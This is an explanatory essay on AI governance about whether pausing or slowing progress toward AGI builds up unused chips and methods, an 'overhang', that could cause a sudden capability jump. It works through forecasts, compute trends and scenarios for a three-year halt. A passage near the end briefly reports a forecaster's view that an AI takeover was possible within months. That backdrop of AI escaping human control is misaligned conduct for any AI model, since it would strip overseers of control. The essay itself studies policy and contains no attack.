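# Gradual capability growth versus overhang risk in a slower path to AGI

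## What a slower path to AGI is, and what an overhang is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of capable people. A slower path to AGI is any course on which it arrives years later than it could have. Governments or companies might choose the delay, or it might come from a shortage of chips or electricity, or from researchers lacking an idea they need. The attraction is that people get time to use, test and regulate weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The main objection is that chips and better methods may accumulate in the meantime. Writers on AI call this accumulation an overhang, and it could cause AI to improve in a sudden jump later.

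Suppose every AI company stops training more capable models for three years while chip factories keep running. People who have thought about this case disagree sharply about what would happen when training resumes.

In a comment on the post *against argument from overhang risk*, a reader of the forum LessWrong expected an enormous jump after a pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card ran AI models about four times as well as the card before it. After three more generations like that, a dollar would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing. The reader added another factor of 64 for better methods and a factor of 8 for companies doubling their spending every year. Multiplied together, these factors would give the first training run after the pause about 32,000 times the effective computing power of the last one before it.

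That figure is probably too high even if the reasoning is sound. Nvidia had been releasing a new generation of cards about every two years, which cuts the hardware factor from 64 to 8. Hardware and spending together then give a factor of 64, which happens to match the long-run trend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) puts the doubling time of training compute at about six months since the early 2010s, or six doublings in three years. Better methods would increase the total further.

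The post argues the opposite. Chip makers plan around their customers, and a pause would remove some of the most eager ones. Investment in chip research, factories and data centres would fall, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, so a company could not do three years of it in the first month after the pause. Capabilities would therefore rise again, on this view, but would not quickly reach the level they would have had without a pause. Another commenter replied that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs. Existing models already earn money, so demand for chips would hold up, and about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain. Assuming that "the chip factories keep running" therefore means accepting much of the argument for a jump.

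*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reduces the dispute to two simple models. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and companies return to that curve as soon as they are allowed to. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays progress by three years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not know where. The answer also matters to a leading company that pauses alone, because under the second model it permanently gives up its lead.

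### The working vocabulary

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI models. In practice it means specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that powers them. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, mostly for customers. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let developers get the same capability from less compute or more capability from the same amount. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic progress into "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for the quality of the methods.

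Frontier models are the most capable models in existence. A pause stops their improvement for a set time, while pacing only slows it.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far surpassing human experts. It is called an intelligence explosion if AI systems drive it by improving AI, with each gain speeding up the next. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), defines the start of takeoff as the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up its AI. Takeoff ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the group's worked example, this takes 1.5 years at full speed.

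A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger in time for people to act on it. The timing is the hardest condition to meet, because an incident two weeks before the next, far stronger model arrives leaves people little time to act.

### Arrival, speed and continuity

People who say they want AI to go slowly may want AGI to arrive late, the period just before and after it to be long, or each system to be only a little better than the one before. A policy can help achieve one of these goals while making another harder to achieve.

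People often mistake continuous progress for slow progress. A 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a takeoff forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest. Any point on the mountain is about as high as the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that. The forecast includes no sudden leap, but it would leave a legislature perhaps one electoral term to respond.

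Writers had been calling forecasts of this kind "slow takeoff", which added to the confusion. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had classified takeoffs only by how long they take. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. By that standard, Davidson's "slow" takeoff is moderate. A gradual takeoff can also bring AGI sooner than a sudden one, because partly capable systems speed up research along the way, while a sudden takeoff can't start until someone has a key insight.

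Restrictions can also affect the arrival date and the speed of takeoff differently. The AI Futures Project points out that restrictions imposed early mostly delay the Automated Coder and lengthen takeoff by less. A pause can even delay the final milestone while speeding up the climb to it. Gan models a takeoff in which compute doubles every six months, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, and the full-speed climb takes 18 months. If the leading lab reaches the Automated Coder and stops for a year, its compute quadruples during the pause, and by Gan's equations it then finishes the climb in about 11 months. The final milestone arrives only about five months late. The world gets an extra year with the Automated Coder but goes through the later stages roughly seven months faster.

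Whether that is a good trade depends on which months are worth most. *Against argument from overhang risk* illustrates the worry by comparing a gain of one point of capability in each of ten periods with a gain of none for nine periods and all ten points in the last. Both courses reach the same level on the same date, but the second leaves people little time with the intermediate systems, from which they might learn the most about handling the most capable ones.

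The most direct risk of an overhang is that capabilities will grow quickly. Growth could still be continuous, since a company with 64 times its old compute could train several intermediate models before using all of it. But the company might skip them, especially if a rival is close behind.

### What writers have meant by "overhang"

"Overhang" originally had a narrower meaning. In the early 2010s, researchers worried that chips would keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stayed out of reach. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote that when the software came, there would be a "computing overhang" of huge amounts of cheap computing power ready to run it. The AIs could copy themselves, or people could copy them, across the existing machines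 until they outnumbered humanity. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the same definition and adds the opposite case, in which the software arrives before the hardware is cheap. The first powerful AIs would then be very expensive, and for a while there would be few of them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the point to argue for a quick takeoff. He defined a system's rate of improvement as the effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. A participant in the reading group questioned this, asking why a project that had nearly reached human-level AI wouldn't already have bought the hardware if it was cheap and helpful.

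This objection weakens the original argument a lot, because developers who are free to use more chips generally do. It has much less force when something such as a law, a treaty or a voluntary pause stops them, and the later meaning of "overhang" applies to exactly those cases. *Cruxes for overhang* defines the size of an overhang as how far leading companies could raise capabilities at short notice, mainly through bigger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute, so a possible hundredfold increase counts as two.

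LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry first drafted in 2012, uses the term differently, for situations where new algorithms exploit existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. This kind of overhang can exist without any restriction, simply because nobody has thought of the better algorithms yet. *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* extends the term beyond AI to cases where work on a technology stalls while its inputs keep improving.

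The same event can involve a large overhang in one of the two main senses and none in the other. According to a reader's comment under *Cruxes for overhang*, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. Suppose AGI arrives early, with the same ratio, at a company that used all 10,000 of its chips for the training run. The company cannot scale up the run because it has no more chips, so there is no overhang in the newer sense. But when training ends, those chips become free and can run 1,250 copies of the AGI at once, at 8 chips per copy, which is a large overhang in the older sense.

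Now let a rule hold training runs at 10,000 chips while the company's stock grows 64-fold, to 640,000.

| | Possible scale-up of the largest training run | Copies the company can run |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, every chip in use | none | 1,250 |
| Later AGI, training capped | 64-fold (1.8 orders of magnitude) | 80,000 |

Delay makes both numbers bigger, but the first row already allows for many copies. The number of copies also grows with the size of the model. By the same comment's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the chips that trained it can run three times as many copies. Davidson's example is far larger. A training run of 10³² operations over four months implies hardware that does about 10²⁵ operations a second. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of that hardware can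 run 100 million AGIs. OpenAI argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would leave a smaller compute overhang. Even if that is right about spare chips, the chips used for training could still run many copies.

The older sense has become less common, as AI Impacts noted in reply to the comment, but it still matters because a single training run can produce a capability that nobody had before, and anyone with a copy of the model can then run it many times over.

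From here on, an overhang means unused hardware or methods that could raise AI capabilities quickly once someone can and wants to use them. This is close to AI Impacts' newer definition, but it counts methods as well as chips. A hardware overhang consists of chips and data centres that frontier training or AI research is not yet using. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers know but do not use, or could easily find but have not found.

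Chips can count as "unused" here even while they are running. For example, one of the AI Futures Project's proposals is a pause during which companies must devote all their compute to serving customers. Every chip would be in use, but the whole fleet would still count as a hardware overhang because its owners could turn it back to training when the pause ended. Once AI can do AI research, they could also use those chips to run more copies of it as researchers.

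Catch-up is the faster-than-usual progress that may follow when a restriction or bottleneck ends. AI Impacts says an overhang does not matter if a rule lasts and nobody can evade it. But rules do lapse, and the AI Futures Project calls compute that accumulates under an international agreement "dry tinder", which could feed a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

### The order of the questions

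Anyone judging a particular slower path should first establish why it is slower, because a legal cap on training, a shortage of chips and a missing idea leave different things unused. That reason is needed to estimate how much unused hardware and how many unused methods would build up. A large stock would produce a fast jump only if developers could put it to use quickly, so their speed has to be estimated too. The same estimates help in judging the rival proposal, which is to go faster now so that nothing accumulates.

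The benefits of a slower path depend on what people learn from deploying and studying weaker systems, and on whether warning shots lead anyone to act. Gan, following Bostrom, splits the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the risk of catastrophe per month of having AI at a given capability level in the world. Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance to a more capable model. Spreading the same advances over more months adds state hazard and, in the simplest model, leaves step hazard unchanged. The worry about overhangs is that a rushed step is more dangerous than the same step taken slowly. If the added time reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure and any rushed steps increase it, the slower path is safer, and the remaining choice is which form of slowdown leaves the smallest overhang.

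## Find out why progress is slower

Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 when it could have arrived in 2030. Investors may have lost patience, researchers may have needed five years to find a missing method, or governments may have banned large training runs. The delay is the same in each case, but the inputs that build up during it are very different. If the money ran out, companies bought fewer chips and used the ones they had. If governments banned large runs, companies may own five years' worth of new chips that they have never used for frontier training. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a sudden jump in capability. Estimating that risk requires knowing, for each cause, which inputs stop growing, which keep growing, and who could use the unused stock first.

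### A shortage of money, power or chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore prefer to pay for a smaller step, perhaps tenfold, and see how the resulting model sells before they pay for the next one. How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a model to releasing it. Epoch estimated lead times for different scales of investment:

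| A company's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Get a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Get a new leading-edge chip factory built | 4–5 years |

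Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of lead time, and these delays accumulate. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would exist around 2030, but Epoch expected it around 2035 because of the longer lead times.

The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch acknowledges that lead times might lengthen only half as fast as it estimated. The argument also applies to a company's whole stock of chips. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies moved chips from other work.

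Vladimir Nesov predicts a deeper slowdown in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. Training compute has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies keep spending more. Nesov argues that they can't keep increasing spending beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, training compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as the price of computing falls. A 2,000-fold increase would then take 22 or 23 years instead of six, so the world would not repeat this decade's growth until about 2050.

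One commenter thought this was too pessimistic and counted chips instead of dollars. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips become 1.2 times as efficient each year, compute grows about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov then allowed for spending to rise by about 10 percent a year, which gives nearly the same figure and means the level he had projected for 2050 would arrive around 2045. Another commenter asked why chips would keep improving once chip makers' research budgets stopped growing. Nesov answered that the price trend had continued despite many specific doubts, and that progress would slow even more if the trend ended. He doesn't particularly expect this scenario, but he can't rule it out.

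The slowdown had not begun by 2026. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov writes that model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), will probably never grow faster than it did in the year to September 2026. He roughly estimates that models with 2 trillion parameters were possible in 2025 and models with 20 trillion in 2026, but that 200 trillion won't be possible until 2028 and 2,000 trillion until 2032, so each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the last.

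A shortage of this kind leaves little hardware unused, because companies that can't get enough chips don't let the ones they have sit idle. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 30 percent a year for ten years. But by July 2026, he says, the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50 percent since December, and many chips were still running at full capacity six to eight years after they were made. Owners could switch some of those chips from serving customers to training, but no rule stops them from doing that now, so they will probably use up this reserve gradually. New supply would also come gradually, since a new factory takes years to build and then produces chips month by month.

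There are exceptions. A company with chips but no electricity could switch them all on when a power plant opens. A financial crash could also leave data centres idle. Nesov expects that a slowdown around 2029–2030 would bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant, and a buyer who still had money could then buy a lot of compute cheaply. But the stock of idle chips should be smaller than after a long pause in which chip factories kept running, because few companies order new chips during a crash.

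### A missing idea

Current methods might also stop producing better models while companies can still afford more compute. The abilities Wiblin thinks models may lack include learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar problems and coming up with original research insights. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project adds learning continually on the job, though he isn't sure AI needs it to speed up AI research.

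Compute can keep growing in this case. Existing models earn money, so companies build data centres to run them, and the chips in those data centres would be available for a new method as soon as someone found it. The plateau could then end abruptly. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo suggested that a late takeoff should be extremely fast for this reason. He added that the first methods to work would probably waste a lot of compute, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

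Whoever found the idea and could get enough chips would benefit first. That might be one of today's leading companies, but ideas are harder to predict than data centres, and a competitor that learned of the idea could use it on its own chips.

How much compute accumulates during a plateau depends on how well existing AI sells. If disappointing models scare investors away, a slowdown that began with a missing idea leads to a shortage of money. This is roughly what happens in Nesov's scenario, where developers run out of natural text to train on, their methods for training models to reason turn out mostly to bring out abilities the models already had, and funding stops growing. If sales stayed healthy, far more compute would accumulate.

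### Slowing down on purpose

Governments could slow AI even while chips, money and ideas were still available. If only one country does this, its rivals limit how long the slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. If the Americans halted, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from using American methods and training on the outputs of American models. An American slowdown meant to preserve the lead could therefore last about a year at most.

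That is still long enough for a large stock to build up. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a company's compute would quadruple over the year. The American companies would be the first to use this stock, and they would probably be in a hurry, since the government would lift the restriction when China was about to catch up. Chinese companies would have no such stock, because they would never have stopped training. American companies currently can't protect their models from a determined foreign government, but the AI Futures Project thinks that if they used the year to improve their security, they might even end up with a larger lead.

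An agreement among several countries could last years, possibly decades. Frontier training would stop wherever inspectors could check, but chip factories would keep running unless the agreement covered them too. People would also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies might generate training data and save it for later. The first to use the accumulated chips, methods and data could be a government that left the agreement or anyone with a data centre that the inspectors had missed. If the agreement expired, everyone could start using them on the same day.

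| Cause of delay | What stops or slows | What keeps growing | Unused hardware | Who could use it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, power or chips run short | Growth of compute, and with it experiments | Better methods, more slowly | Little, except chips without power or after a crash | Owners who get power, or buyers with cash |
| An idea is missing | Gains from current methods | Compute, while existing AI sells well | Potentially a lot | Whoever finds the idea and has chips |
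| One country slows its companies | Frontier training in that country | Its chip stock, and all AI work abroad | About a year's growth | The slowed companies, under pressure from rivals |
| Several countries pause | Frontier training under inspection | Chips, unless the agreement limits them, and cheaper ways to run models | Potentially the most | A country that leaves, or owners of hidden data centres |

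A delay can have several causes at once. For example, a government might cap training just as investors were losing interest, and far fewer chips would then accumulate than in a pause during a boom.

### Which causes are live

Chips were scarce in 2026, but AI progress was fast, and most of the well-known forecasts moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the easiest to follow because the group keeps publishing updates, but they are easy to misread because the updates use several milestones.

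In the winter of 2025–26 the group's dates were fairly late. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the date by which he gave it a 50 percent chance of existing, was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2032. Some newspapers reported that the group had pushed its dates back dramatically, but they had compared its old single most likely year with its new medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares medians with medians and shows smaller changes. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

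Most of this lengthening came from repairs to the group's model, not from news about AI. With Lifland's settings, one version of the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. The new model gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from the AI Futures Project's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it had fully automated coding. Only about one year came from slower expected growth in compute and staff, which is the part attributable to a shortage. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also predicted that growth in training compute would slow.

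By April the dates were earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. (The update gives Lifland's old date as early 2032, half a year earlier than in the December post.) The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, based on the time a person takes to do them. Both forecasters had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half.

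In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 2027 to 2030 for its team's median dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also added two new ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In his version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo thought AI was already doubling engineers' speed and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The method tracks the uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, giving a date of May 2028. The revenue and task-length methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three.

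A bigger change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI much. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the group's model, it comes after the Automated Coder, so most of the August range now looks late.

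Other people still expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for later dates and doubts that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Even within the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead said in August that the Automated Coder had a 40 percent chance of arriving after January 2030 and a 20 percent chance of arriving after January 2035.

Wiblin shortened his own timelines by about a year in 2026 but still saw a real chance of a wait until the mid-2030s. Some of his reasons involve a missing idea. Models may lack abilities that current training can't easily supply, and practice on coding, where a computer can check the answer, may do little for messier work such as running a business. His other reasons involve a shortage. Compute might still limit research even after AI replaced the researchers. Chip supply could also tighten around 2030,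 because AI companies have grown partly by taking chips and memory away from phones, computers and games, and will eventually run out of production to take over. Both unplanned causes remain possible, but under the November forecasts they have less time to take effect before AI automates AI research.

### Why deliberate slowing became the main question

As the dates came closer, people who had treated a slower path as something that might happen on its own began to discuss whether to choose it. In 2023, Wiblin decided not to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause, but in July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the downsides. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all said they wanted to be able to coordinate a pause if the evidence ever justified one. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement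 calling for an international effort to build the tools for managing the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, after the METR report, one prominent forecaster thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which some of its earlier forecasts left unclear. A government decision to slow AI would therefore not prove the new dates wrong, and the group discusses such decisions separately, as policy. Its members agree that aggressive slowing would be good at about the time of the Automated Coder, but disagree about whether starting now would be clearly good or only neutral to slightly good.

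A pause has support, but governments may never agree to one. Still, the overhang question has become more practical. If progress slows before AI automates AI research, a deliberate decision is now a more likely cause than it seemed in the winter. Unlike other causes, such a decision can leave companies with chips they are able to use but not allowed to.

### Pauses and plateaus

AI could jump after a three-year pause because companies could build up compute that they weren't allowed to train with, but three years of weak investment wouldn't create the same surplus. If compute doubled every six months throughout the pause, companies would end it with 64 times as much as the rules had let them use for training. In the plateau that Nesov and the commenter discussed, compute grows 1.4-fold to 1.56-fold a year. After three years companies would have about three or four times as much as before,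 and they would have been training with it all along. Better funding could speed progress up again, but companies would have no large stock of unused chips to draw on.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff in the later ones. One reason is that a late date suggests each improvement is hard or expensive to find, which would slow takeoff too. Later takeoffs may also depend more on designing chips and building factories, which takes longer than improving software.

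The AI Futures Project's simulations show a similar pattern. In 17 percent of them, better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed take less than about 70 percent as long as the one before. The share is 35 percent among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. But a law that delays AGI by eight years doesn't make AI research any harder, so neither result is a reason to expect a slow takeoff after a pause.

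Even without a law, Kokotajlo doubts that late takeoffs will be slower, because compute might pile up first. He and Forethought may be thinking of different plateaus. Forethought's reasoning best fits a plateau where every step is difficult, and Kokotajlo's best fits one where a single idea is missing and companies keep buying chips.

Chip rental prices only partly distinguish these cases. Falling prices during a plateau would suggest that hardware was idle, but high prices could mean either that chips are scarce or that they are busy serving customers but could be switched to a new method. Comparing total compute with the largest training runs is more informative. In a shortage, training tends to take a growing share of the chips. If total compute keeps growing while the largest runs stay the same size, a hardware overhang is building up, even if nobody has ordered a pause.

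## Estimate how much unused computing power would build up

A company's hardware overhang, in orders of magnitude, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the largest training run it could carry out at short notice and the largest it has done so far. Using a logarithm means the effects of separate causes can be added. For example, a company with ten times as many chips as before (1.0) that can also put twice the usual share of them into a single run (0.3) has an overhang of 1.3.

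Some overhang exists even when no rule restricts anyone. Companies use most of their research compute for experiments, generating training data and training models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went into the final training runs of released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 percent. OpenAI could have put far more of its chips into one giant run, but it needs the experiments to learn what to train. The useful number for judging a pause is how much the ratio of available compute to compute used in final runs grows during it.

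### Spending, better chips and longer runs

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the cost of those runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips explain most of the difference. Performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

Part of the extra cost comes from longer runs, because a company that trains for longer also pays for the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5, which is roughly the yearly growth in spending per month of training. (The figures cover different years and different sets of models, so the close fit is partly luck.)

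Longer training runs could add very little to an overhang. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company that started later would have better chips and methods. On the trend it describes, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027 and would already last more than seven months in December 2026. A company coming out of a halt could therefore lengthen its next run by perhaps 15 percent, which would also delay the result.

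Chips would keep improving if chip makers kept developing them, but the pace would be uneven. Epoch AI found that chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, after a gain of only 23 percent the year before. A three-year halt might include one or two jumps as large as the one in 2025. But most of the growth in computing power has come from spending, which is also the hardest part to predict once a government has banned the training runs that the money was partly meant for.

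### A three-year halt, worked twice

Suppose a halt freezes the largest runs at their present size for three years and then ends overnight.

If the world keeps installing chips at its usual pace during the slowdown, and the stock doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years. A company that then puts its usual share of chips into its next large training run can make that run 64 times the size of the last one, an overhang of about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

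If demand for chips collapses instead, companies return to training with the budgets they had before, and only the chips have improved. If computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, an earlier Epoch AI estimate, the same money buys 1.35³ ≈ 2.5 times as much computing after three years, an overhang of 0.4 orders of magnitude. At the more recent estimate of 1.49-fold a year, it would buy 3.3 times as much.

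These answers differ by a factor of 26. When the largest runs grow fivefold a year, companies normally need 2.6 years to add a factor of 64, but less than seven months to add a factor of 2.5. Depending on which answer is right, the hardware left unused by the same halt would make up most of the lost time or hardly any of it.

Both versions are extreme. Doubling every six months is about the pace of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips has grown more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly still, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

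The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a rate that gives 64-fold growth in three years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock tripled every year while theirs quadrupled, they would hold 36 to 47 percent after three years. That is possible, but companies barred from frontier training would have less reason to outbid everyone else for chips.

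The collapse version is probably wrong in the other direction, because new chips add to the existing stock even when purchases are flat. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so that year's purchases supplied two thirds of it. If buyers spent the same amount in each of the next three years, on chips that improved 1.35-fold a year, the stock would grow nearly fivefold (ignoring chips that wear out).

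| Chip supply during the halt | Possible growth of the largest run | Overhang in orders of magnitude | Time that growth normally takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every six months | 64-fold | 1.8 | 2.6 years |
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as since 2022 | 36-fold | 1.6 | 2.2 years |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales | 16-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 years |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 5-fold | 0.7 | 1 year |
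| Demand collapses and old budgets buy better chips | 2.5-fold | 0.4 | 7 months |

Raw computing power is a poor measure of how many copies of a model companies could run, because running models also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold. If those rates held for three years, agent capacity would grow about 97-fold and computing power about 18-fold. One year of data is weak evidence for a three-year projection, but an overhang in the older sense (hardware ready to run many copies) could be several times larger than the table suggests.

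### Old trend line or old growth rate

The table gives only the size of the run a company could pay for. *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, lists four considerations that determine how much that size matters.

It is unclear whether a company that resumes training would return to its old trend line or only to its old growth rate. Fivefold annual growth over three years multiplies training compute by 125, more than any row of the table shows. Even with a 16-fold larger stock of chips, a company would have to put about eight times its usual share into one run to get back to the trend line. A company that used 10 percent of its research compute for final runs would need about 80 percent, leaving only 20 percent for experiments.

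A company might also get less out of a giant training run than the trend implies. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, chips alone don't improve a company's models very much. A run of 10²⁸ operations should go better for a company that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman doesn't know how much better.

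AI progress also feeds further progress. New models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and user data, and they help with the research itself. A pause reduces all of these, so AI progress is less likely to catch up fully afterward than if only the training runs had stopped.

The risk also depends on how the rule ends. If it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in a hurry after a rival's breakthrough, companies could use the whole stock at once. They couldn't do that if regulators raised the limit in steps. Companies might also evade the rule. Inspectors can find training runs above 10²⁶ operations far more easily than runs above 10²⁰, and as chips accumulate, more people can afford a run of any given size.

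Stein-Perlman's remaining question is how much worse late, rapid progress is than steady progress. That depends much more on what people would have done with the time than on how many chips there are.

Stein-Perlman thinks the claim that slowing AI generally creates an overhang is far too strong. Making compute more expensive, for example, doesn't leave companies with a stockpile of cheap chips. A cap on training compute is the most likely to create an overhang, and the size of that overhang depends mostly on what chip makers do when their customers can't do bigger training runs.

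### Would chip makers keep building?

The main reason to expect demand for AI chips to hold up if frontier training were restricted is that this training uses a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running freely available models, and uses such as ranking social media posts. If final training runs take at most 23 percent of the five developers' compute, the highest share that Denain and Wu found, they take at most about 11 percent of the world's. A rule that stopped only those runs would directly remove perhaps a tenth of demand. This bound is rough because the 23 percent comes from a much smaller company and measures spending rather than operations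 performed.

Customers would probably use whatever compute was freed from training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. Serving customers also pays. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

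A ban on better models might lead companies to cut back on chips, because they order them years ahead, partly in the expectation of having better models to sell. Their spending is already stretched. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on lenders and investors, who have been willing to provide money so far. Epoch AI describes about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's chips for Anthropic's use, backed largely by Anthropic's commitment to pay for years, and thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But lenders made those loans while revenue was multiplying, and they might refuse to make more if models stopped improving.

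A halt could also reduce the leading companies' profits. In the first half of 2026, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about four months. If a halt kept the best closed models from improving, the downloadable ones would soon catch up, and the leading companies would have to lower their prices. That would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than the chip makers, because downloaded models also need chips.

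The market in late 2026 supports the first case, at least for the early part of a halt. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, and chip makers had already been short of parts in 2025, when advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. While demand exceeds supply, some buyers can drop out without reducing chip sales. But some of the waiting buyers want chips for bigger training runs, so we can't tell from the current shortage how much unmet demand would remain under a ban.

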